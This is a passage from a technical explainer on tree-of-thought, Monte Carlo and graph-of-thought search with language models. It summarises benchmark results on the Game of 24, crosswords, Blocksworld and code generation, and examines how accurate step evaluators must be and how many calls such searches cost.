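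At the second level, both good states can lead to 4 and 6. The search counts the results as two states because their thoughts came in a different order, so they take up two of the three places in the beam. A program could easily spot this duplicate by comparing the numbers, but Sharon describes reliably detecting duplicates in ordinary text as an open problem. The final call combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

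The middle label, "likely", means only that a few quick attempts did not settle whether the numbers can make 24. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) gives a version of the evaluation prompt that includes 5, 7 and 8 as a worked example. The example shows two failed attempts, then labels the numbers "likely" because they are within a reasonable range, but no combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24.

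### Long's version, with a checker written in code

Long (2023) independently proposed a similar scheme in the same month, in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*. According to *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024), the main difference is that Yao and colleagues use the language model itself as the evaluator, while Long uses a separate checker, which can be ordinary code or a trained network.

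Long tested the scheme on small Sudoku-like grids, in which every row and column must contain each digit once. GPT-3.5 filled in a few cells at a time, and code checked the board after each call. The controller backtracked if the board broke a rule or if it had tried more than five continuations from the same position. Within a limit of 100 rounds, the system solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of ten 4×4 puzzles and eight of ten 5×5 puzzles. Prompts with worked examples but no search solved about half of the 4×4 and 5×5 puzzles. Those prompts also lacked the checker, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of backtracking from the benefit of code rejecting illegal boards.

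### Results on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from a website that ranks them by how long people need to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on numbers 901 to 1,000. These are harder than most of the set, but people still solve 80 to 90 per cent of them, in about 10 to 15 seconds each, according to a dataset page on Hugging Face.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Uses a perfect checker? |
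|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 7.3% | no |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | no |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | no |
| Direct answer, revised up to 10 times | 27% | yes |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | yes |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | yes |
| Tree search, b = 1 | 45% | no |
| Tree search, b = 5 | 74% | no |

The tree beat the best of 100 chains by 25 points, even though the chains were scored by coverage, which needs only one correct chain per puzzle, while the tree relied on GPT-4's own labels to choose which partial solutions to keep. With 100 puzzles, that gap is too large to attribute to chance. The search also generated slightly fewer tokens than the 100 chains.

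An analysis of the errors helps to explain this. After the first equation, about 60 per cent of the chains had no valid continuation that could reach 24. A chain that begins "4 + 9" on the puzzle above has failed after three symbols, but the model still writes the other two equations. Even a beam width of 1 helps to avoid such openings, because the controller compares several first equations before keeping one.

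Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 solved 19 per cent of the puzzles with tree search and 3 per cent with a chain of thought, and tests that mixed the two models suggested that its proposals limited it more than its evaluations did. In *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023), the open-weight model LLaMA-2-70B solved 37 per cent at a beam width of 1, compared with 7.2 per cent with self-consistency.

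The game is a convenient test of tree-of-thought search but not a practical use for it, because a conventional program can try every possible sequence of equations almost instantly. A puzzle has at most 36 options for the first equation, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, which makes 3,888 sequences.

### Creative writing and crosswords

The second task has no single right answer. Each of its 100 inputs is a set of four random sentences, and the model must write a coherent four-paragraph passage in which each paragraph ends with one of those sentences. In an example from Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm*, the passage has to connect doing a handstand, the smell of seared steak in space, using sign language to deter an admirer, and the different impressions people have of you.

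The tree for this task is very small. GPT-4 writes five plans and votes five times for the best, then writes five passages from the winning plan and votes again. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence of the results from 1 to 10. The average was 6.19 for direct prompting, 6.93 for a chain of thought that made one plan first, and 7.56 for tree search. Some of the researchers also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree-search passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and judged the two passages similar in the other 38.

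A simpler method, in which GPT-4 wrote a passage directly and then revised it up to five times, scored slightly higher than tree search. The revisions raised the average score from 6.19 to 7.67. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91. Extra calls evidently helped with this task, but the experiment gives little reason to arrange them in a tree.

Crosswords need a much deeper search. Yao and colleagues used 20 mini crosswords with five words across and five down in a 5×5 grid. Each thought fills in one word, and later thoughts may not change letters already on the board, so a solution takes at most ten steps. The depth-first search works as follows:

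1. The controller converts the words on the board into letter constraints for the remaining clues. If the first letters of a vertical word are T and M, for instance, its clue appears with "tm" followed by three blanks.
2. Five proposal calls suggest which clue to answer next and with what word, and give a confidence level for each suggestion. The controller combines them into one sorted list.
3. After adding a word, the controller asks for each remaining clue whether any word could still fit. If the model labels even one clue "impossible", the controller prunes the state and backtracks.
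4. After at most 100 steps, the controller outputs the board with the most words filled in, or the first such board if there are several.

The researchers also tested versions with a component removed, and a version in which an answer key picked the best board the search had visited.

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
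| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree search, best visited board | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Tree search without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree search without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Tree search solved four of the 20 games. Backtracking made the largest difference to word accuracy. Without it, the controller kept adding the most promising word and could overwrite earlier ones, but got only a fifth of the words right. An early wrong word constrains every word that crosses it, so repairing the board is harder than going back to before the mistake.

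Pruning helped on average but also removed correct solutions. Crosswords use rare words, and GPT-4 judged a correct board impossible because it took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the full solution in four games, three of which the search with pruning failed to solve within its 100 steps. It output only one of the four because its rule for choosing the final board was poor. For the same reason, the search with pruning reached the solutions to seven games but returned only four.

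### Which tasks suit tree search

Yao and colleagues chose these three tasks because GPT-4 did badly on them. The gains were small when they ran the two-stage voting tree from the writing task on more ordinary tests: 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several facts to answer.

| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 51% | 73% |
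| Chain of thought | 86% | 82% |
| Tree search | 90% | 83% |

Tree-of-thought search correctly answered four more questions than a chain of thought on GSM8K and one more on StrategyQA, differences that could easily be due to chance. A single chain already solved so many GSM8K problems that search had few errors left to correct. On StrategyQA, the researchers attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge, and branching cannot supply a fact that the model does not have.

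Tree search therefore helps most when the model often takes a wrong early step, can also produce a right one, and can tell the two apart before the solution is complete. The Game of 24 meets all three conditions. The crosswords only partly meet the third, because the evaluator does not recognise some words.

Later research supports this pattern but puts more weight on checking. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that search works best where a program can verify the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. In those areas, they report typical gains of 10 to 40 per cent over a single completion that always takes the most likely token. They find only marginal gains over strong simple methods in open-ended writing, which fits the result for repeated revision above. For easy or short problems, they recommend a small self-consistency vote or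 re-ranking complete answers rather than search.

The choice of search rule also depends on the task. Sharon finds that researchers mostly use beam search or similar methods for shallow problems whose answers are easy to check. They prefer depth-first search or Monte Carlo tree search for programming, planning and crosswords, where an early error may only show up many steps later.

### Monte Carlo tree search: RAP

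The evaluator described so far scores a state from its text, usually before the search has explored what follows from it. Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through Go programs, repeatedly plays out a sequence of moves to the end and uses the result to revise the estimated value of every step along the way. If a move looks good at first but usually leads to a bad result, its estimated value gradually falls.

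*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models in a method called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). The same model is prompted both as an agent that suggests actions and as a world model that predicts the state each action leads to. In Blocksworld, a planning test about rearranging stacks of blocks, an action might be "pick up the orange block", and the predicted state describes where all the blocks are afterwards. Stating the position makes it easier to see which moves are legal next.

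Each iteration has four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, the controller repeatedly moves to one of the current state's children until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* The agent suggests several actions there, and the world model predicts the state after each one.
3. *Simulation.* The controller continues from a new state by repeatedly taking the action with the highest immediate reward, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
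4. *Back-propagation.* The controller uses the rewards along the path to update the estimated value, Q, of each action on it.

In the selection phase, the controller chooses the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) + w √( ln N(s) ÷ N(c) ),

where N(s) is the number of earlier visits to the current state, N(c) is the number of visits to the child that the action leads to, and w sets how much the search explores. Suppose the controller has visited a state 10 times. One child has a value of 0.6 after 8 visits and another has 0.4 after 2 visits. With w = 1, the totals are 1.14 and 1.47, so the controller tries the less-visited child despite its lower value. With w = 0.2, the totals are 0.71 and 0.61, and it stays with the child that has done better so far.

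The rewards can combine several signals: the probability the model assigns to an action, the agreement among several predictions of the next state, the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether a step is correct, and task-specific rules. Some of these need the model's token probabilities. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) notes that commercial interfaces often do not provide them, and its version of RAP uses a separate evaluator instead.

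Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, on Blocksworld problems whose shortest solutions take two, four or six moves.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |
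| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

Search let the smaller model outperform GPT-4 on short plans and match it on long ones. Part of the gain came from knowledge of the game that the researchers had built into the controller, which offered the model only legal moves and gave higher scores to states that met more of the goal's conditions. With chain-of-thought prompting, the models had to keep track of the rules themselves.

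The advantage was smaller where the controller had no such help. On GSM8K, RAP with 10 iterations got 48.6 per cent right, against 46.8 per cent for self-consistency with 10 chains. Taking a vote among the answers from RAP's iterations raised its score to 51.6 per cent. An iteration takes several model calls and a chain takes one, so RAP made more calls in this comparison.

### LATS: search with outside feedback

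RAP predicts the effects of actions, and its predictions may be wrong. When an action can be carried out, the controller can observe its effects instead. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built LATS around this idea in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. Actions include submitting a search query, clicking on a website and running a program, and each state contains the results along with the model's reasoning.

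LATS keeps the four phases of RAP and adds two operations. After expansion, an evaluation step gives each new state a starting value,

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s),

where LM(s) is a score that the model writes after seeing the result of the action, SC(s) is higher for actions that came up in several samples, and λ sets the balance between them. After a failed attempt, a reflection step asks the model to summarise what went wrong and suggest a better approach. The controller adds this text to later prompts, so that even a failed branch can improve the rest of the search.

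For programming tasks, each state is a complete program. The model writes a few tests, and the controller runs the program on them and uses the share passed as the reward. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, GPT-3.5 solved 83.8 per cent with LATS, 63.1 per cent with RAP and 54.4 per cent with Yao and colleagues' tree search. GPT-4 solved 92.7 per cent with LATS and 91.0 per cent with Reflexion, which revises one program at a time using test results and written reflections. For GPT-4, nearly all of the gain came from the feedback, and the tree added about three problems.

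Zhou and colleagues also tested LATS on 100 questions from HotpotQA, where the controller received feedback after each attempt on whether the answer was correct. Users would not normally have that information, so the results are not comparable with those of ordinary question answering, but the other methods received the same feedback. LATS answered 63 per cent correctly, while the best of 250 independent attempts with ReAct, a scheme that alternates reasoning with searches, reached 42 per cent. LATS's accuracy fell to 58 per cent without reflections, to 42 per cent when depth-first search replaced Monte Carlo search, and to 37 per cent without the model's own scores.

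The same researchers compared the tree methods on the Game of 24 with GPT-3.5. Yao and colleagues' method solved 20 per cent of the puzzles, close to the original 19 per cent, while RAP solved 40 per cent and LATS 44 per cent. The better search rule thus doubled the same model's success rate. The test did not use outside feedback, which is LATS's main addition.

LATS assumes that the controller can return to an earlier state. In a text puzzle, it can do so just by resending the earlier text, but it cannot unsend an email or undo a purchase.

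### Graph of thoughts: merging branches

Branches of a tree cannot combine, so if one contains a good first half of an answer and another a good second half, the search has to choose between them. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a thought have several parents. Its controller can generate new thoughts, merge several into one, or send a thought back to the model for improvement.

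Their main example is sorting a long list of digits, which GPT-3.5 often got wrong because it lost or added repeated digits. The procedure resembles merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm:

1. One call splits the list into shorter lists.
2. Separate calls sort each short list, several times over, and the controller keeps the best version of each.
3. Further calls merge the sorted lists in pairs, again with several attempts, until one list remains.

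Code scores each attempt by its error, which is the number of neighbouring pairs of digits in the wrong order plus the number of missing or surplus digits. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 0 and the output is 0, 1, 3, the order is right but one 3 is missing, so the error is 1.

On lists of 128 digits, merging sorted sublists had a median error about 62 per cent lower than a tree search and cost more than 31 per cent less. On lists of 32 digits, it brought almost no improvement over the cheaper of the two tree searches that Besta and colleagues tested, but its advantage grew with the length of the list. Shorter lists are easier to sort correctly, and combining sorted lists is easier than sorting a long one from scratch.

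Besta and colleagues also give a more general argument for merging, based on the volume of a thought, which they define as the number of earlier thoughts that could have influenced it. In a single chain of about 1,000 thoughts, the last thought can draw on all the others, but reaching it takes about 1,000 sequential steps. In a tree with the same number of thoughts, where every state has two children, a final thought comes after about ten steps but can draw only on the thoughts along its own branch. If the branches merge again in pairs, the final thought can draw on nearly all the others in fewer than 20 steps.

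The controller follows a plan of operations fixed before the first call, so the developer has to know in advance how to divide the task and combine the parts. The sorting experiment therefore compares a procedure designed around merge sort with tree searches that had no such plan, and much of the improvement probably comes from dividing the list. If nobody knows how to divide a task, merging helps less, and the controller again depends on the evaluator to find a good branch.

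## How accurate the evaluator must be

An evaluator's mistakes harm a tree search in two ways. If a correct step scores too low, a beam search drops it permanently. If a hopeless state scores too high, the search uses calls to extend it. In the Game of 24 example above, extending the dead end 5, 10 and 13 takes one proposal call. If that call lists six equations and the evaluator labels each one three times, it takes another 18 evaluation calls. The dead end also takes up a place in the beam that could have gone to a better state.

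### Surviving several rounds of pruning

If only one path leads to a solution, and it survives each round of pruning independently with probability q, then it survives T rounds with probability qᵀ.

| Chance of surviving one round (q) | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

A Game of 24 puzzle takes three rounds and a mini crossword takes up to ten, so an evaluator accurate enough for Game of 24 can be too weak for crosswords.

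The value of q depends on the number of competing states as well as on the evaluator. Suppose the controller keeps only the top-scoring state, and each score contains a random, normally distributed error. Suppose also that, without error, the correct state would score two standard deviations of that error above every wrong state. The correct state then scores highest 92 per cent of the time against one wrong state, 76 per cent against five, and only 55 per cent against twenty, because each additional wrong state might receive a score high enough to beat it by chance.

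*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but also that a wrong one gets the top score, so a larger budget does not always help. A wider beam is safer, because a beam of width b loses the solution only when at least b wrong states outscore every correct one. The risk still accumulates with each round. Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep states that score well but differ from one another, since similar states probably share scoring errors. This improved search by 17 to 35 per cent on average without further training.

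### Tree search with a simulated evaluator

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate an evaluator has to be before tree search is worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model, wrote programs, and an evaluator scored them. The researchers compared three ways of using the scores:

- *Re-ranking* generates five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score, so it is a form of best-of-k.
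- *Iterative correction* revises the best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if a score exceeds 0.99 or if three rounds in a row bring no improvement.
- *Tree search* adds one clause or one line of code at a time. To score a partial program, the model completes it in several ways, and the controller uses the highest score among the completed versions.

The task in the Spider and Bird datasets is to answer a plain-English question by writing a query in SQL, the standard database language. For GSM8K, the model wrote Python to solve the school mathematics problems.

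The simulated evaluator had access to the correct answers, so its scores could be perfect. Chen and colleagues then randomly inverted a chosen share of the scores, for instance by turning a 1 into a 0. Inverting 10 per cent of them made the evaluator at most 90 per cent accurate.

When the evaluator was at most 80 per cent accurate, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction on all three datasets. At 90 per cent, its results improved sharply and it began to overtake them. Re-ranking improved steadily as accuracy rose, while iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. On the SQL tasks, all three methods needed an evaluator that was about 80 per cent accurate to beat a single completion that always took the most likely token.

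Even a perfect evaluator did not always make tree search the best method. On Bird, iterative correction solved 32.7 per cent of the questions and tree search 29.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues examined the 25 questions that only iterative correction answered correctly. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. Such ties are common early on because all the partial programs may score 0 until the model happens to complete one correctly, and the controller then has no basis for choosing between those that tie. A perfect check of finished programs may therefore give no guidance on the first steps, which tree search is supposed to improve.

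### Real evaluators on the same tasks

For the real evaluators, Chen and colleagues asked a model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They then paired correct programs with wrong ones and counted how often the correct one scored higher. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
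| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B with execution results | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with execution results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only on GSM8K. For SQL, running the query helped more than using a stronger model. The researchers examined 50 of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that could not run. They therefore gave such queries a score of 0 and showed the evaluator the output of the others.

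GPT-4 Turbo was too expensive for the full experiments, so the next table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution results, to the perfect evaluator. The figures are percentages of questions solved.

| Dataset and evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Spider, perfect | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
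| Bird, perfect | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, perfect | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, neither of the more elaborate methods was significantly better than re-ranking on any dataset. The GSM8K figures for tree search come from only 100 of the 500 problems because it was so slow. On the SQL tasks, the evaluator was about 90 per cent accurate on the test pairs, but tree search gained nothing. An accuracy of 90 per cent is therefore better treated as a minimum, since it does not guarantee that tree search will help.

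One likely reason is that the test pairs were fixed, while a search keeps producing new programs and selects those that score well, even when they are wrong. In an extreme case on GSM8K, CodeLlama both wrote and evaluated the programs. When asked for a corrected program, CodeLlama often added explanations in English. These raised the score because they shared words with the problem, but they stopped the program from running. Iterative correction solved 10.2 per cent of the problems, against 39.7 per cent for re-ranking.

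Chen and colleagues also looked at questions that re-ranking answered correctly and tree search did not, using their best evaluator for each task. A wrong program had outscored a correct one in 17 of 28 such cases on Spider, 12 of 24 on Bird and 6 of 9 on GSM8K. In the rest, the search had stopped before it found a correct program. Searching longer might fix those cases but would make the method even slower.

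Chen and colleagues estimate from their simulations that tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods, mainly because it completes so many partial programs. In their tests with real evaluators on Bird, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question, compared with 16 to 24 for re-ranking and 41 to 85 for iterative correction. That is about 15 to 22 times as long as re-ranking but only 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction.

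### A better proposer or a better evaluator?

In the Game of 24, a much weaker evaluator is enough. Yao and colleagues tested mixtures of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 puzzles with a beam width of 5. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested mixtures of the same models on the same puzzles with the same beam width. They reported how often the evaluator's top-ranked final candidate was correct and how often any final candidate was correct.

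| Proposer | Evaluator | Yao and colleagues | Wang, Jain and colleagues, top candidate | Wang, Jain and colleagues, any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% | 30% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | random choice | not tested | 0% | 4% |

An evaluator can only choose among solutions the proposer has written. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the proposer raised the success rate by more than 40 points in both studies. With GPT-4 as the proposer, making the same change to the evaluator added 10 points in one study and 6 in the other.

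The search still needs a good evaluator, because pruning at random almost never left a correct solution. But once the evaluator was moderately good, spending more on it helped little. With GPT-4 in both roles, the 100 puzzles cost $159.87 at August 2023 prices, and 76 of them had at least one correct final candidate. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the cost fell to $33.53 and the number of puzzles to 72. The four extra puzzles therefore cost about $32 each, compared with 47 cents each for the first 72. The cheaper combination is practical in this game because code can pick out the correct candidate.

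Repeating the evaluation was not clearly worthwhile either. With one evaluation per state rather than three, the top candidate was correct for 73 puzzles instead of 74. Wang, Jain and colleagues call the loss significant, perhaps because the share of all final candidates that were correct fell further, from 40 to 35 per cent.

Game of 24 is unusually tolerant of evaluator mistakes because it has only three rounds and a beam of 5 leaves room for error. After two equations, the evaluator only has to judge whether two numbers can make 24. Judging an SQL query is harder, and a better evaluator made more difference there. Adding execution results to CodeLlama's evaluations raised the success rate of re-ranking on Spider from 57.5 to 65.5 per cent without any change to the proposer. The experiments suggest spending first on a proposer that can write the right step and on any check that code can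 run. A stronger evaluator model is worth paying for only if the cheaper one often discards correct states.

### How often GPT-4 accepted its own wrong answers

An evaluator can have high overall accuracy and still fail to detect mistakes. Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge its own answers on samples from five datasets. TheoremQA contains university-level problems, MATH contains competition problems for school students, and CSQA tests common sense. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy of an evaluator that accepts every answer.

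| Dataset | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | 93% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | 55% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | 67% |
| CSQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | 91% |

GPT-4 accepted more than half of its wrong answers on every dataset. It scored 93.7 per cent at evaluating its answers on GSM8K, but accepting every answer would have scored about as well, because most of them were right.

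This seems to conflict with GPT-4 Turbo's 93.8 per cent on GSM8K in Chen and colleagues' tests, but there the model had to tell a correct program from a wrong one. The programs came from CodeLlama, a much weaker model whose mistakes were probably easier to spot. GPT-4's own mistakes were on the few problems it found hard.

The wording of the evaluation prompt matters too. On MATH, GPT-4 rejected 46 per cent of the wrong answers when asked for a yes or no, but only 15 per cent when asked for a score from 1 to 10. Tree-of-thought prompts sometimes use such scores. A search can still work if all the scores are too high, as long as better states score higher than worse ones, but if nearly all states get the same score, it can't rank most of them.

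### Process reward models

Developers can train a model to score each step of a solution instead of prompting a general model to do it. The trained model is called a process reward model, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. A process reward model usually estimates whether a step could still lead to the right answer, which is the estimate a search needs.

*ProcessBench* (2024) tested how well evaluators could find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. Trained process reward models usually did worse than general models with a suitable prompt, and they did particularly badly on harder problems.

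Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether such a model could guide a search. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen2.5 family and its process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions by the score of the last step gave an average accuracy of 72.7 per cent. Beam search reached 71.9 per cent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2 per cent, although both generated considerably more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8 per cent of the problems, so the scores sometimes failed to identify a correct solution.

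The scores were also least reliable early in a solution, when the search depends on them most. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-eight avoids the early scores by waiting for complete solutions. A greedy search, which keeps only the top-scoring step, did no better with 20 candidates per step than with six, as one would expect if more candidates also bring more chances of a misleading score. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one pair of models, but they expect the same result wherever a process reward model has these weaknesses.

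### Whether evaluators now reach 90 per cent

More recent work tests reasoning models as evaluators. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

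An evaluator can score well by accepting everything, so the benchmark uses balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of wrong items rejected, and guessing scores 50 per cent. Balanced accuracy is also close to the accuracy measure in Chen and colleagues' simulation, where errors were equally common on correct and wrong programs.

GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent on single steps and 89.7 per cent on whole solutions. It was less accurate at locating the first mistake, scoring 70.6 per cent when asked directly and 76.7 per cent when it labelled every step. The trained process reward models scored between 39 and 64 per cent on single steps. Weak prompted evaluators failed as GPT-4 had, by marking nearly every step as correct.

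*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) tested newer models on the same solutions, using a longer prompt that requires a description, severity and evidence for each mistake. It also tested juries, in which several calls judge a solution separately and then discuss their findings. The scores below are balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the same two shares, which drops sharply if either is low.

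| Evaluator | Prompt | Balanced F1, single steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | original | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | original | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | longer | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | longer | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | longer | 69.5 |
| Jury of five different models, including GPT-5.4 | longer | 84.4 |
| Jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b | longer | 82.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B, the best process reward model | none | 60.3 |

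None of these evaluators reaches 90. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than its predecessor, probably more because of the longer prompt than because of the model. The small jury beat Opus 4.6 at 16 per cent of the cost, although it made about 11 calls for each solution.

More reasoning before the verdict also makes an evaluator more accurate. Pandit and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Voting among many quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought almost no improvement.

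Whether the 90 per cent requirement is met therefore depends on the task:

- *School mathematics.* GPT-4 Turbo already passed the threshold in 2024 when it compared correct and wrong programs.
- *SQL.* GPT-3.5 Turbo reached about 90 per cent with execution results. Current models should do better, but the newer benchmark covers only mathematics.
- *Complete olympiad solutions.* GPT-5 is practically at the threshold.
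- *Single steps of olympiad solutions.* The best evaluators remain a few points short.
- *Long reasoning in science, coding and general subjects.* Evaluators are far below the threshold. On DeltaBench, which tests this, the gpt-oss-120b jury had a balanced F1 of 61.5 and Opus 4.6 one of 58.4.

An evaluator that catches nearly all wrong solutions can also reject many correct ones. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a jury check 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a competition for school students. It found a fault in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with a right one. Some of those 505 may contain real mistakes that did not affect the answer, but a controller that pruned every solution with a reported fault would still discard about a third of the right answers.

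These figures only roughly indicate how well a search would work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that judging final answers and finding wrong steps are different abilities. Chen and colleagues' tree search scored completed programs, so it is fairer to compare their threshold with the results for whole solutions. A search that scores unfinished solutions depends on judging individual steps, which evaluators do less well.

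An evaluator that only checks for mistakes, even if it catches all of them, can still keep steps that cannot lead to a solution. In the earlier Game of 24 puzzle, it would keep the dead end "4 + 9 = 13" because the arithmetic is correct. To prune that step, the evaluator has to predict whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. The olympiad benchmark does not test this kind of prediction.

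## Counting calls, tokens, money and waiting time

A stronger evaluator, a wider beam and repeated scoring all make a search cost more. Published cost figures for the same search can differ severalfold, partly because researchers count calls differently and partly because they convert calls into tokens and money differently. Waiting time needs a separate calculation, because parallel calls cost as much as sequential ones but finish much sooner.

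### Call counts for each scheme

Self-consistency takes k calls, one for each chain of thought, because ordinary code counts the votes. Best-of-k also takes k calls if code scores the candidates, and 2k if a separate model call grades each one.

In self-ask, the number of model calls grows linearly with the number of hops, h. Each extra hop adds one call if a search engine answers the follow-up questions, and two if the model answers them in separate calls.

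Breadth-first tree search creates at most b × k new states at each of its T levels. *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) gives its call count as O(b·k·T), which means at most a constant times this product. Doubling the beam width therefore roughly doubles the number of calls, but the constant can be large, as the next example shows.

| Scheme | Model calls per problem | Example |
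|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistency | k | 20 chains: 20 |
| Self-ask with a search engine | h + 1 | 3 hops: 4 |
| Self-ask with separate answering calls | 2h + 1 | 3 hops: 7 |
| Breadth-first tree search | O(b·k·T) | b = 5, k = 3, T = 3: in the order of 45 |
| RAP, with N iterations, d actions per state and depth L | O(N·d·L) | N = 10, d = 4, L = 6: in the order of 240 |

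The number of calls in a depth-first search depends on how often the controller backtracks. With five proposal calls per state and a limit of 100 steps, the crossword search by Yao and colleagues could take up to 500 proposal calls for one puzzle, plus the calls that check the remaining clues. An easy puzzle might take a small fraction of that.

### One Game of 24 puzzle, counted two ways

Katz and colleagues applied their formula to the Game of 24 with a beam width of 5, three candidates per state and three levels. Extending five states at each of three levels takes 15 proposal calls. These create 45 new states, each of which takes one evaluation call, for a total of 60 calls.

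The three candidates per state are an assumption, since Yao and colleagues do not report a number. Even with three, the search would make fewer than 60 calls, because it starts from one state rather than five. It extends one state, then three, then five, which takes nine proposal calls and 27 evaluation calls, or 36 in total.

A count closer to the original experiment has to include two more details. One proposal call lists several candidates, and the evaluator scores each new state three times. Let m be the number of candidates on each list and v the number of valuations per state. The first level takes one proposal and each later level takes b, so the search makes

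1 + b(T − 1) proposals and v · m · (1 + b(T − 1)) valuations.

Yao and colleagues used b = 5, T = 3 and v = 3. The value m = 8 below is only an illustrative assumption.

| Level | Proposals | New states | Valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
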